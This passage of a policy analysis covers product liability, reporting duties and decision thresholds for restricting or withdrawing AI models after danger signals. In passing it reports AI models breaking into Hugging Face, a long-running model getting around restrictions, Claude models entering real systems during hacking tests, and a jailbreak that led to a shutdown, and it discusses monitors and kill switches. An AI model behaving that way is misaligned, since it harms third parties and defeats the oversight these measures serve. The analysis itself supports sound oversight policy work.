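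A company that is unsure whether it has to report may investigate, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the CPSC presumes that the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have revealed. A slow or careless investigation is therefore a much weaker excuse for not reporting, though the period starts only once the company has received some warning. If a similar rule had applied to OpenAI's monitoring alert of 27 June 2026, the ten days would have run out at about the time its models broke into Hugging Face.

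A report doesn't automatically lead to a recall. CPSC staff often conclude that no correction is needed, and the law generally bars the agency from publishing what a company has reported. This keeps some information from the public, but it makes companies less afraid to report a danger they are unsure about.

Delay can lead to civil penalties of up to $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series, according to a legal article on Mondaq, and the CPSC has imposed penalties above $15 million at least five times since 2023. Some violations are also crimes.

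In January 2025 the CPSC announced that Fitbit would pay $12.25 million to settle charges over its Ionic smartwatch. Customers had reported that the battery overheated and burned them, and in 2020 Fitbit released a software update to reduce the problem. More reports of burns followed, but according to the CPSC, Fitbit did not report them immediately. AI developers could easily make the same mistake if they assume a patch has removed a danger before anyone has checked that it works.

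The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes another case in which a company received more than 150 reports of a defect before telling the CPSC. The company paid $11.5 million, even though it had a safety compliance programme at the time.

The agency's legal position is now uncertain. In August 2025 it lost the quorum it needs to act as a commission, after its members had voted to hand virtually all its powers to the chairman. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, noted in April that no court had ruled on whether this was legal. The reporting rule also covers physical products much more clearly than chatbots.

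### Does passing the required tests protect the maker?

In American injury lawsuits, passing the required tests usually helps the maker but does not settle the case. A jury may treat compliance as evidence that the product was reasonably safe and still find it defective. The American Law Institute takes this position in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, and Congress wrote a similar principle into the Consumer Product Safety Act. Regulators often set only a minimum standard, and may have set it before anyone knew about the danger.

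The main exception is pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a doctor had inflated a balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's artery above the maximum pressure on its label, and it burst. The FDA had approved the catheter after a detailed safety review. Federal law bars states from adding their own requirements for devices approved this way. The Supreme Court ruled, by eight votes to one, that this also blocked the Riegels' state-law claims about the catheter's design and label. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer breaks the FDA's requirements.

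A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a claim over a drug. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after an injection of the anti-nausea drug Phenergan went wrong. The FDA-approved label warned about the danger but did not rule out the riskier way of injecting the drug. Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval protected it from the claim, but lost by six votes to three. The law on prescription drugs had no clause like the one for devices, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA. The majority held that a drug company is always responsible for its label, partly because it knows more about the drug than the FDA does.

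AI developers have less protection than either company because no federal agency formally approves their models. Officials reportedly approved Claude Fable 5 before its launch, but only informally. If Congress created a formal approval process, it would have to decide whether people could still sue the developer of an approved model under state law. *Wyeth* is the better precedent for models that a developer runs itself, since the developer can improve its safeguards at any time and is usually the first to see evidence of a problem. Protection like Medtronic's would make more sense for a product that its maker cannot change without permission.

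### Duties after the sale

Many American states require a seller to warn customers about a danger that it discovers after the sale. Under the *Restatement*, this duty depends on four conditions:

- the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk
- it can identify the people who need a warning, and they probably don't know about the risk
- it can reach them, and they can act on the warning
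- the risk is serious enough to justify the cost of warning them

The duty to recall is much narrower. A seller is normally liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered a recall under a specific law, or if the seller started one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. A broader duty could force a car maker to retrieve millions of old cars each time it invented a better brake. Lawmakers and regulators can weigh such costs better than a jury looking at one accident. But a company that starts a voluntary recall takes on a legal risk it could have avoided by doing nothing.

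These reasons are much weaker for a model that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can replace it without retrieving anything, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Courts that apply the old rule without considering the reasons for it would protect AI developers from an expense they mostly don't face. The reasons apply better to models whose weights are public.

### The new European rules on defective software

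*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* lets people in the European Union claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving that its maker was careless. It covers products first placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. But a substantially modified product counts as new, so a large enough update could bring an older model under the new rules.

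A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Passing required tests helps the maker's case, but it is a complete defence only if following the law caused the defect. If a product fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

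Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), makers of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Software makers generally cannot use this defence while they control the software, which they do for as long as they can supply updates. They can also be liable for failing to supply an update that the product needed to stay safe. The directive's preamble adds that a maker that designs a product to be able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm.

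A maker can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Its own ignorance is not enough. Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027 after it passes every test. In March, researchers publish a new method that exposes a fault, and in June the fault injures a user. The developer might have had a good defence in January, but by June it would struggle because the method was public and the model was still under its control. It could argue that Article 11 lets it choose the state of knowledge at release, because the article refers to knowledge at release "or" during the period of control. Courts will have to decide whether to accept that reading, which would weaken the idea of continuing responsibility.

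The table compares how courts would treat four common arguments from a maker. American rules vary by state.

| Maker's argument | American injury law | New EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| The product passed every required test | Useful evidence, and a bar to the claim only if federal law overrides state law | Useful evidence, and a defence only if the legal requirement caused the defect |
| The fault appeared after sale | Often a defence to a defect claim, though the maker may have had to warn | No defence if the fault is in software the maker still controls |
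| Nobody could have discovered it | Helps in most states | A complete defence, unless the country has excluded it |
| A criminal exploited it | Can defeat the claim if the crime was unforeseeable | Does not reduce liability if the product was defective |

Under the EU rules, individuals can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Property used only for work is excluded, as is any data used for work. Companies cannot claim, so Hugging Face could not have used these rules to recover its own losses. The rules also don't treat information as a product, and a developer might argue that a chatbot's harmful answer is only information. But the preamble expressly includes AI systems among software products, so victims will probably do better by challenging the system's design than by challenging the wording of one answer.

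Germany passed its new product liability law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, but Austria had only a draft on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). EU directives bind governments and normally give people no direct claim against a company, so Austrian victims may have to rely on the old law until parliament passes the new one. Januschewsky, who builds software, advises developers to prepare as if the new law already applied, since Austria has little freedom to change its contents.

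### What the chatbot lawsuits claim about testing

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself that April. They believe ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. The *First Amended Complaint* lists seven claims, including negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness.

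The Raines allege that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the complaint quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2025). PPC Land reports the allegation that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into seven days. According to an encyclopedia article on *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI responds that Adam had been suicidal for years, had sought advice elsewhere and had tricked the chatbot.

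The length of the tests matters most to the negligence claims, because the jury must decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care. Under strict liability, thorough testing would not excuse a defective design. Under an unusual California rule from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once claimants show that a product's design caused an injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer would then need records like those ISO 14971 requires, showing which risks it had accepted and why.

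The court must first decide whether ChatGPT is a "product", a question that a law firm's article, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use*, calls central. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a similar case against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed. She treated the company's app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims.

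The number of lawsuits has since grown quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June. California courts have combined many of the private cases into one coordinated proceeding.

The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also say that the company rushed from one release to the next without enough testing. The first accusation points to a risk for any developer that advertises good test results. GPT-4o's April 2025 update scored well on safety tests that did not measure sycophancy, so a broad claim of safety based on those scores would have been misleading even if every score was accurate. Iowa separately claims in its lawsuit that OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents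 was itself a source of danger.

These are accusations, and the states' complaints share large identical passages, so the eight lawsuits are not independent assessments of the evidence. But they could reveal internal records that regulators and researchers have never seen, including records of which tests OpenAI planned and which it skipped.

### Would a safe harbour make developers test more?

A safe harbour protects a company that meets set conditions from some kinds of liability. Supporters argue that without one, a company that looks for faults creates evidence against itself. If a developer tests a model, finds a danger and fixes only part of it, a claimant can use the test report to show that the developer knew about the danger, while a rival that never ran the test can say it was unaware.

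Federal courts and many states don't let claimants use later safety improvements to prove that a product was defective, because companies might then be reluctant to make them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the state's version of this rule does not cover strict liability. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to forgo an improvement, and risk many more injuries and lawsuits, just to keep it from being used as evidence. That reasoning is convincing when customers can trace their injuries to the product, but much less so when they can't. Under *Ault*, the Raines could try to use OpenAI's later safety improvements as evidence for their strict liability claims.

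Opponents worry that a company with legal protection would stop looking for faults. Suppose a released model has a 10% chance of containing a fault that will do $100 million of damage. A $2 million search would find the fault in time to prevent the damage. The search is worthwhile because it prevents $10 million of expected damage, and a developer that expected to pay for all the damage would run it.

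If victims could trace only one-tenth of the damage to the model, the developer would expect to pay $1 million and would save money by not searching. Current law can therefore produce too little testing, as supporters of a safe harbour claim. But complete immunity for passing the required tests would make the problem worse. The developer would expect to pay nothing, so it would have even less financial reason to search, especially after release, when new evidence is most likely to appear. It would also gain from lobbying for easy tests.

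It makes more sense to protect companies for reporting a fault, which requires them to reveal something, than for passing a pre-release test, which only confirms what they already knew. Arnold & Porter (2008) describes a CPSC programme at the time in which companies agreed to report under objective criteria and in return received protection from civil penalties for late reporting. Similarly, in US aviation, the FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional rule violation to NASA within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

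An AI safe harbour could reduce fines for a developer that keeps searching for dangers as an agreed standard requires and promptly reports what it finds. Victims should still receive compensation, because otherwise they would bear their own losses so that the developer had an incentive to test. The protection should end if the developer reports a danger and then keeps selling the model without an adequate fix. A developer could still flood the regulator with trivial reports to protect itself, so the regulator would need clear criteria for what to report and enough staff to read the reports.

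## How much evidence should trigger a restriction or a withdrawal

A developer that reports a danger promptly still has to decide what to do with the model while people investigate. The table compares six cases where someone faced a similar decision.

| Case | What it had passed | What showed the danger | Who decided | Time to act | Response | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Safety tests and an A/B test | Users' complaints | OpenAI | Four days from the start of the rollout | Rollback | None, as the update never came back |
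| Claude Fable 5 | Thousands of hours of attacks on its safeguards | A narrow jailbreak | US Commerce Department | About a day after officials heard | Worldwide shutdown | A new classifier, with promises to the government |
| OpenAI's long-running model | The company's existing evaluations | Staff saw it get around restrictions | OpenAI | Not published | Pause in staff use | Retraining, a new monitor and a replay of past failures |
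| Claude models that entered real systems | Checks that missed the behaviour | Old test transcripts | Anthropic | Up to three months for the first incidents found | Halt to hacking tests, with models left on sale | Sealed test environments and a new classifier |
| Vioxx | Approval trials | A trial in 2000 and another in 2004 | Merck, after the FDA had settled for a new label | Over four years from the first trial | Warning, then withdrawal | Answers about heart risk, but it never came back |
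| Boeing 737 MAX | FAA certification | Two crashes | FAA | Over four months from the first crash, three days from the second | Warning, then grounding | Safe flight without relying on a fast response from pilots |

In most of these cases, the tests did not cover what later went wrong. Fable 5 was the exception, because its testers expected narrow jailbreaks. The early evidence often also had a less worrying explanation, such as a protective effect of naproxen, pilot error or a badly configured test. As far as the public record shows, nobody had decided beforehand what evidence would allow the product to return.

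The speed of the response had little to do with the amount of harm. Merck kept selling Vioxx, which probably caused tens of thousands of heart attacks, for four years after the first trial with bad results, while the government stopped Fable 5 within about a day over a jailbreak with no known victims. What the decision-makers stood to lose seems to have mattered more. Merck would lose a very profitable drug, while the officials who stopped Fable 5 didn't have to find its customers another model.

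### Deriving a threshold

Suppose someone has to decide today whether to restrict a model and expects much better evidence in two weeks. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the probability that the danger is real.
- *H* is the harm to expect in those two weeks if the danger is real and nobody responds.
- *r* is the share of that harm that the response would avert.
- *C* is the cost of the response, which somebody pays even if the alarm is false.

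Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pH*. Responding costs *C* and leaves an expected harm of *p*(1 − *r*)*H*. Responding is therefore better when *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*H* < *pH*, which simplifies to:

*p* > *C*/(*rH*)

Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports of dangerous abilities a year, and ten of them are right. A new report then has a 1% chance of being right before testing. A quick test confirms 80% of the true reports and 4% of the false ones, so a positive result is 20 times more likely if the danger is real. Over a year, the test confirms eight true reports and about 40 false ones, so a confirmed report has an 8 in 48 chance of being right, or about 17%.

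If a withdrawal would avert all the harm (*r* = 1) and the harm is ten times the cost of withdrawing, the threshold is 10%, so the developer should withdraw the model. If the harm is only three times the cost, the threshold is 33%, and the same evidence is too weak to justify withdrawal.

The starting probability matters as much as the test. If one report in ten were right instead of one in 100, the same positive result would make the report 69% likely to be right. So people who agree about a test result can still disagree about what to do, perhaps because one trusts the source more. The government in effect argued for a high *p* when it stressed that a "highly credible" partner had reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, while Anthropic argued for a low *H* by stressing how little the jailbreak could do.

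### Why milder responses should start earlier

A developer can usually choose from several responses. The table below uses invented costs for a danger that, if real, would do $100 million of harm in two weeks.

| Response | Cost | Share of harm averted | Better than doing nothing if *p* is above | Better than the next milder response if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter | $2 million | 50% | 4% | 4% |
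| Approved customers only | $12 million | 80% | 15% | 33% |
| Withdrawal | $24 million | 100% | 24% | 60% |

A developer should use the last column, because comparing each response only with doing nothing would lead it to restrict its customers too early. Limiting the model to approved customers costs $10 million more than the filter and averts another $30 million of harm if the danger is real, so it is worth the extra cost only if the probability of danger is above 33%. At 17%, limiting access would still be better than doing nothing, but its expected gain would be about $1 million, compared with about $6 million for the filter.

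Now suppose a second, independent test is also positive, and this result is again 20 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. The probability of danger rises from 17% to about 80%, and withdrawal becomes the best choice. If both tests use the same faulty grader, though, the second result adds very little evidence.

Milder responses start earlier in this example because averting the first half of the harm requires giving up much less than averting the rest. This is common, but there are exceptions. If attackers have a universal jailbreak that no available filter can stop, the filter's *r* is close to zero, and the developer should go straight to a stronger response.

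The formula also undervalues investigation. More testing averts no harm by itself, so its *r* is zero and it would never meet the threshold. But the result may change the decision, and a developer should pay for a test when the expected improvement in that decision is worth more than the test costs.

OpenAI scaled its response to the evidence in this way in August 2026, before releasing Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's most serious threshold for hacking. "Cannot rule out" is a very low standard of evidence, but it was enough for OpenAI to start monitoring all internal use of Astra with tools. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September after further tests. Astra had no customers yet, so *C* was fairly low.

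### When the numbers are hard to estimate

Developers publish little about what a response costs. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face breach probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. These figures give some idea of *C* for research inside a company, but not for withdrawing a popular product.

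The harm, *H*, is much harder to estimate. Suppose it could be anywhere from $50 million to $5 billion, and that withdrawal would cost $20 million and avert all of it. The threshold for withdrawal would then be somewhere between 0.4% and 40%, so a probability of 17% could be above or below it. But a $2 million filter that averts half the harm has a threshold of at most 8%, so the developer can add it without a more precise estimate of *H*.

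If the developer must choose a single figure for *H*, it should use the average, not the most likely value. If the harm has a 90% chance of being $50 million and a 10% chance of being $5 billion, the average is $545 million and the threshold for withdrawal falls to about 4%. Nearly all of that average comes from the $5 billion case, so people who want to change the decision will argue about its probability.

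The formula stops being useful for the largest harms. If withdrawal costs $100 million and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the threshold probability is one in 10,000. Nobody can reliably distinguish a one-in-10,000 danger from a one-in-a-million danger, so almost any frightening story could justify a withdrawal. Many people also object to putting a price on mass death.

Alternatively, a developer can specify the evidence directly. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that might help design biological weapons. If evidence showed that someone had used it to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes similar skill to design, the developer would call an emergency meeting and move everyone except safety-critical customers to an older model. Including the harmless organism means the developer doesn't have to wait for an actual weapon.

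### Harm that nobody can undo

Counting only the damage done within the two-week period can make permanent harm look small. Suppose attack code escapes during those two weeks and does $5 million of damage immediately and $195 million over the following years. If the developer counts only the first two weeks, no evidence could justify a suspension that costs $20 million. If it counts all the damage, the threshold is 10%. *H* should therefore include all the later harm that a response now would prevent.

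The formula also treats a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths as equivalent to ten certain deaths. A government may reasonably want to spend more to avoid the first, because a disaster on that scale can overwhelm hospitals or make a whole region unsafe. It could count each death in a disaster several times, but it should publish the multiplier beforehand. Otherwise, an official could choose one to justify a decision already made.

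Suspensions can also do permanent harm. A start-up that builds its only product on one model may not survive a month without it, and a customer who switches to a rival may never return.

### People who depend on the model

*C* should include all users' losses as well as the developer's, because even small losses matter when they happen to enough people. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. For example, the shutdown stopped a software project "in its tracks" for a writer at ServeTheHome, a site about computer servers, because the older Claude models were much less accurate at the task.

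Adding up costs and harms can also hide who bears them. The people who lose a useful tool may not be the people an attacker would have hurt, and a hospital that loses a model overnight could put patients in danger. Fallbacks, such as a tested older model that customers keep ready, help with both problems. If a fallback cuts the cost of withdrawal from $24 million to $12 million, withdrawal becomes better than doing nothing at a probability of 12%, down from 24%.

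### A rival with the same ability

If attackers can switch to another model, withdrawing this one prevents less harm. Suppose 70% of them would switch and do the same damage. Then *r* falls to 0.3, and if the harm is ten times the cost, the threshold rises from 10% to 33%. A 17% chance that the model is dangerous would no longer be enough to justify withdrawing it.

Every developer could use this calculation to justify leaving its model on sale, so a regulator should also calculate *r* for a joint restriction. The argument doesn't apply to a fault such as flattery if the rival model lacks it, because users who switch would be safer.

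### Too many alarms

The developer in the invented example would have about 48 confirmed reports a year, 40 of them false. If it suspended the model for two weeks after each one, and the reports arrived at random, the model would be offline for about 84% of the year. Customers would leave long before the year was over, so a threshold that looks sensible for a single report can be unworkable as a policy.

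Requiring a second independent test of the same quality would cut the 48 alarms to about eight, six or seven of them real. But the two tests together would miss three or four of the ten real dangers. If the developer kept the stricter filter in place after the first positive result, it would still apply to the dangers that the second test missed.

People also start to ignore alarms when most of them are false. O'Brien and colleagues call this alert fatigue and recommend adjusting the monitoring after each false alarm. But a developer that keeps making its monitor less sensitive may eventually miss a real danger.

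### Monitoring with a known rate of false alarms

Researchers have recently been adapting sequential testing, which drug regulators already use, to AI models. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found post-release monitoring plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA. They want monitoring methods to have explicit error rates, and suggest checking first whether the incoming data have changed, then whether the tool's performance has fallen by more than an amount chosen in advance. Statistics can't determine that amount, which depends on the same costs and harms as the threshold.

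Dolin and colleagues left out language models because monitoring is still unsolved even for simpler tools that predict a diagnosis. The correct answer may arrive late or never, and average performance can hide a decline that affects only one group of patients.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains that if monitoring has no end date, repeated ordinary statistical tests will eventually raise a false alarm, even on a perfectly stable model. A newer method, the e-process, avoids this. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and makes fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so setting the alarm at $20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however often someone checks.

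In the simplest version, reaching $20 means that the data are 20 times more likely under one particular change than under no change. If the chance of that change was 1% beforehand, it is now about 17%, as in the invented example, so an alarm isn't necessarily 95% likely to be right. A developer that assumed it was would withdraw models far too often.

*Who Drifted* (2026) shows that the choice of method can greatly affect the rate of false alarms. Developers often use one AI model to grade another, and the grader can change too. If it becomes more lenient, the graded model will seem to improve. The paper compared ways of detecting such changes on two datasets. A rolling test, which it calls the industry default, raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the runs in which nothing had changed. An e-process did so in no more than 3%, and still caught 97% of each kind of change on one dataset and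 between 83% and 100% on the other.

Most of these methods need a stable picture of normal behaviour, which language models may not provide. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate when AI agents learn or when people adapt their inputs. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested monitors meant to detect when a model's reasoning declines during a long conversation. The researchers developed the alarm rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. One rule caught the decline in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. Another caught it in 11 of 18 with Llama and 16 of 18 with Gemma, but also raised alarms in 6 of Llama's 12 stable conversations and 3 of Gemma's 12.

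The samples were small and all three models were far less capable than frontier models, but the result is a good reason not to write a single numerical alarm level into law. A regulator could instead set maximum rates for false alarms and missed dangers, and require each developer to show that its monitor stays within them on its current model.

### Fixed triggers or judgement?

A fixed trigger is useful because people choose it before they know whose product it will stop. It also works quickly, and outsiders can see whether the company obeyed it. OpenAI adopted a firmer rule for its most serious alerts about training and tests after its staff let a hacking test continue despite a real alert. The teams on call are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

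A rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue suits research, because pausing one job causes little disruption. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, the same rule would cause far too many shutdowns. A 30-minute deadline could instead trigger a stricter filter on the chatbot.

A trigger also requires a working way to stop the model, and OpenAI's kill switch failed in September. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a newer system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the output if the system itself fails, so that models can't keep running without a way to stop them.

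Fixed triggers also have weaknesses. They can miss dangers nobody foresaw, and a developer can choose triggers it will never reach. They also become outdated. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework, Axios noted that most of the existing one dated from 2023.

Leaving everything to judgement is worse, because a company can always find a reason to wait. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for promising to pause development "when necessary" and to remove a model "as a last resort" without saying exactly what would trigger either step.

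O'Brien and colleagues recommend using both automatic triggers and human judgment. Automatic triggers suit failures that develop faster than people can respond. Nuclear reactors, for example, shut down when sensors detect abnormal conditions. People need the power to act in cases that the triggers miss. To combine the two, a trigger can set a minimum response that people may only strengthen, as Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale already does with severity scores. Relaxing the response should then require new evidence and a second person's approval.

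More people should be able to stop a model than to restart it. On Toyota's production line, any worker could pull a cord to pause production. In some vaccine trials during the Covid-19 pandemic, the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill, but the board had to investigate and regulators had to review its advice before the trial resumed. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this process can be cumbersome, since AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial.

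### Should the developer or a regulator decide?

A developer can act fastest because it holds the usage records and runs the model, but it bears a much larger share of the cost of a response than of the harm. Suppose it would pay 80% of the cost of a withdrawal and bear 20% of the harm from leaving the model on sale. If it considered only its own money, its threshold would be four times too high, so it would wait for a 40% probability that the model is dangerous when society should want a withdrawal at 10%.

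Moving the decision to a government doesn't guarantee a better threshold. Regulators may restrict a safe model too readily, because the public will blame them for a disaster but may never notice the benefits lost when they stop a safe model. They can also act too slowly, as they did with Vioxx and the 737 MAX, especially when they depend on the company for evidence.

Who decides should probably depend on how disruptive the measure is. The developer should add protections that cause little disruption at once, without asking permission. If it does too little, a regulator could order a short suspension, and a court could decide on a longer one. The regulator could also publish a common method for estimating *H* and *C*, so that two developers with the same evidence don't reach opposite conclusions. Ziosi and colleagues list consistent criteria for acceptable risk as an open problem, so its first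 version would be rough.

### From signal to return

The table combines these pieces into one procedure. Its last column separates what someone has already done or required from what people have only proposed.

| Step | What happens | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare | Before release, the developer lists the findings that would undermine its case for release, with a response and a decision-maker for each | The EU Code requires the list of findings. Matching each one to a response is only a proposal |
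| 2. Start a clock | Staff log the signal and have a fixed time to show that it is false | OpenAI's 30-minute rule for research, and the ten-day limit for investigating consumer products |
| 3. Protect | The developer adds a cheap, temporary safeguard while it checks | OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions before rolling the update back |
| 4. Investigate | Testers reproduce the finding, measure how often it happens and try the same task on other models | Anthropic did part of this for Fable 5. The blind comparison on harder problems is only a proposal |
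| 5. Choose | The decision-maker estimates *p*, *H*, *r* and *C* and picks the response with the largest expected gain | The FAA estimated future crashes for the 737 MAX. None of the AI cases has a published calculation of this kind |
| 6. Tell others | The developer informs the authorities, customers and any other developer with the same fault | Several laws require some reports. A shared clearinghouse for jailbreaks is only a proposal |
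| 7. Set an end date | The restriction lapses or gets a fresh review, which also checks whether it is working | American courts do this with temporary restraining orders. For AI models it is only a proposal |
| 8. Test the repair | Outsiders test it against a standard published before the repair began | Government testers examined Fable 5's new safeguards. A standard published in advance is only a proposal |
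| 9. Return in stages | A small group gets access first, under closer monitoring | Mythos 5 returned first to selected American organisations |
| 10. Update the tests | The failure becomes part of the required evaluations for later models | OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, and built others from its long-running model's failures |

The fifth step will often produce rough numbers, but the decision-maker should still record them. If the developer wrote down a 5% chance of danger and two weeks later has evidence that raises it to 40%, everyone can see that the original decision needs another look. Without a record, the developer can easily interpret each new finding as consistent with what it has already decided.

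In an emergency, such as someone stealing a model's weights or using the model to attack a hospital, staff should cut off access before estimating probabilities. The developer should name these emergencies in the first step and authorise the staff on duty to act alone.
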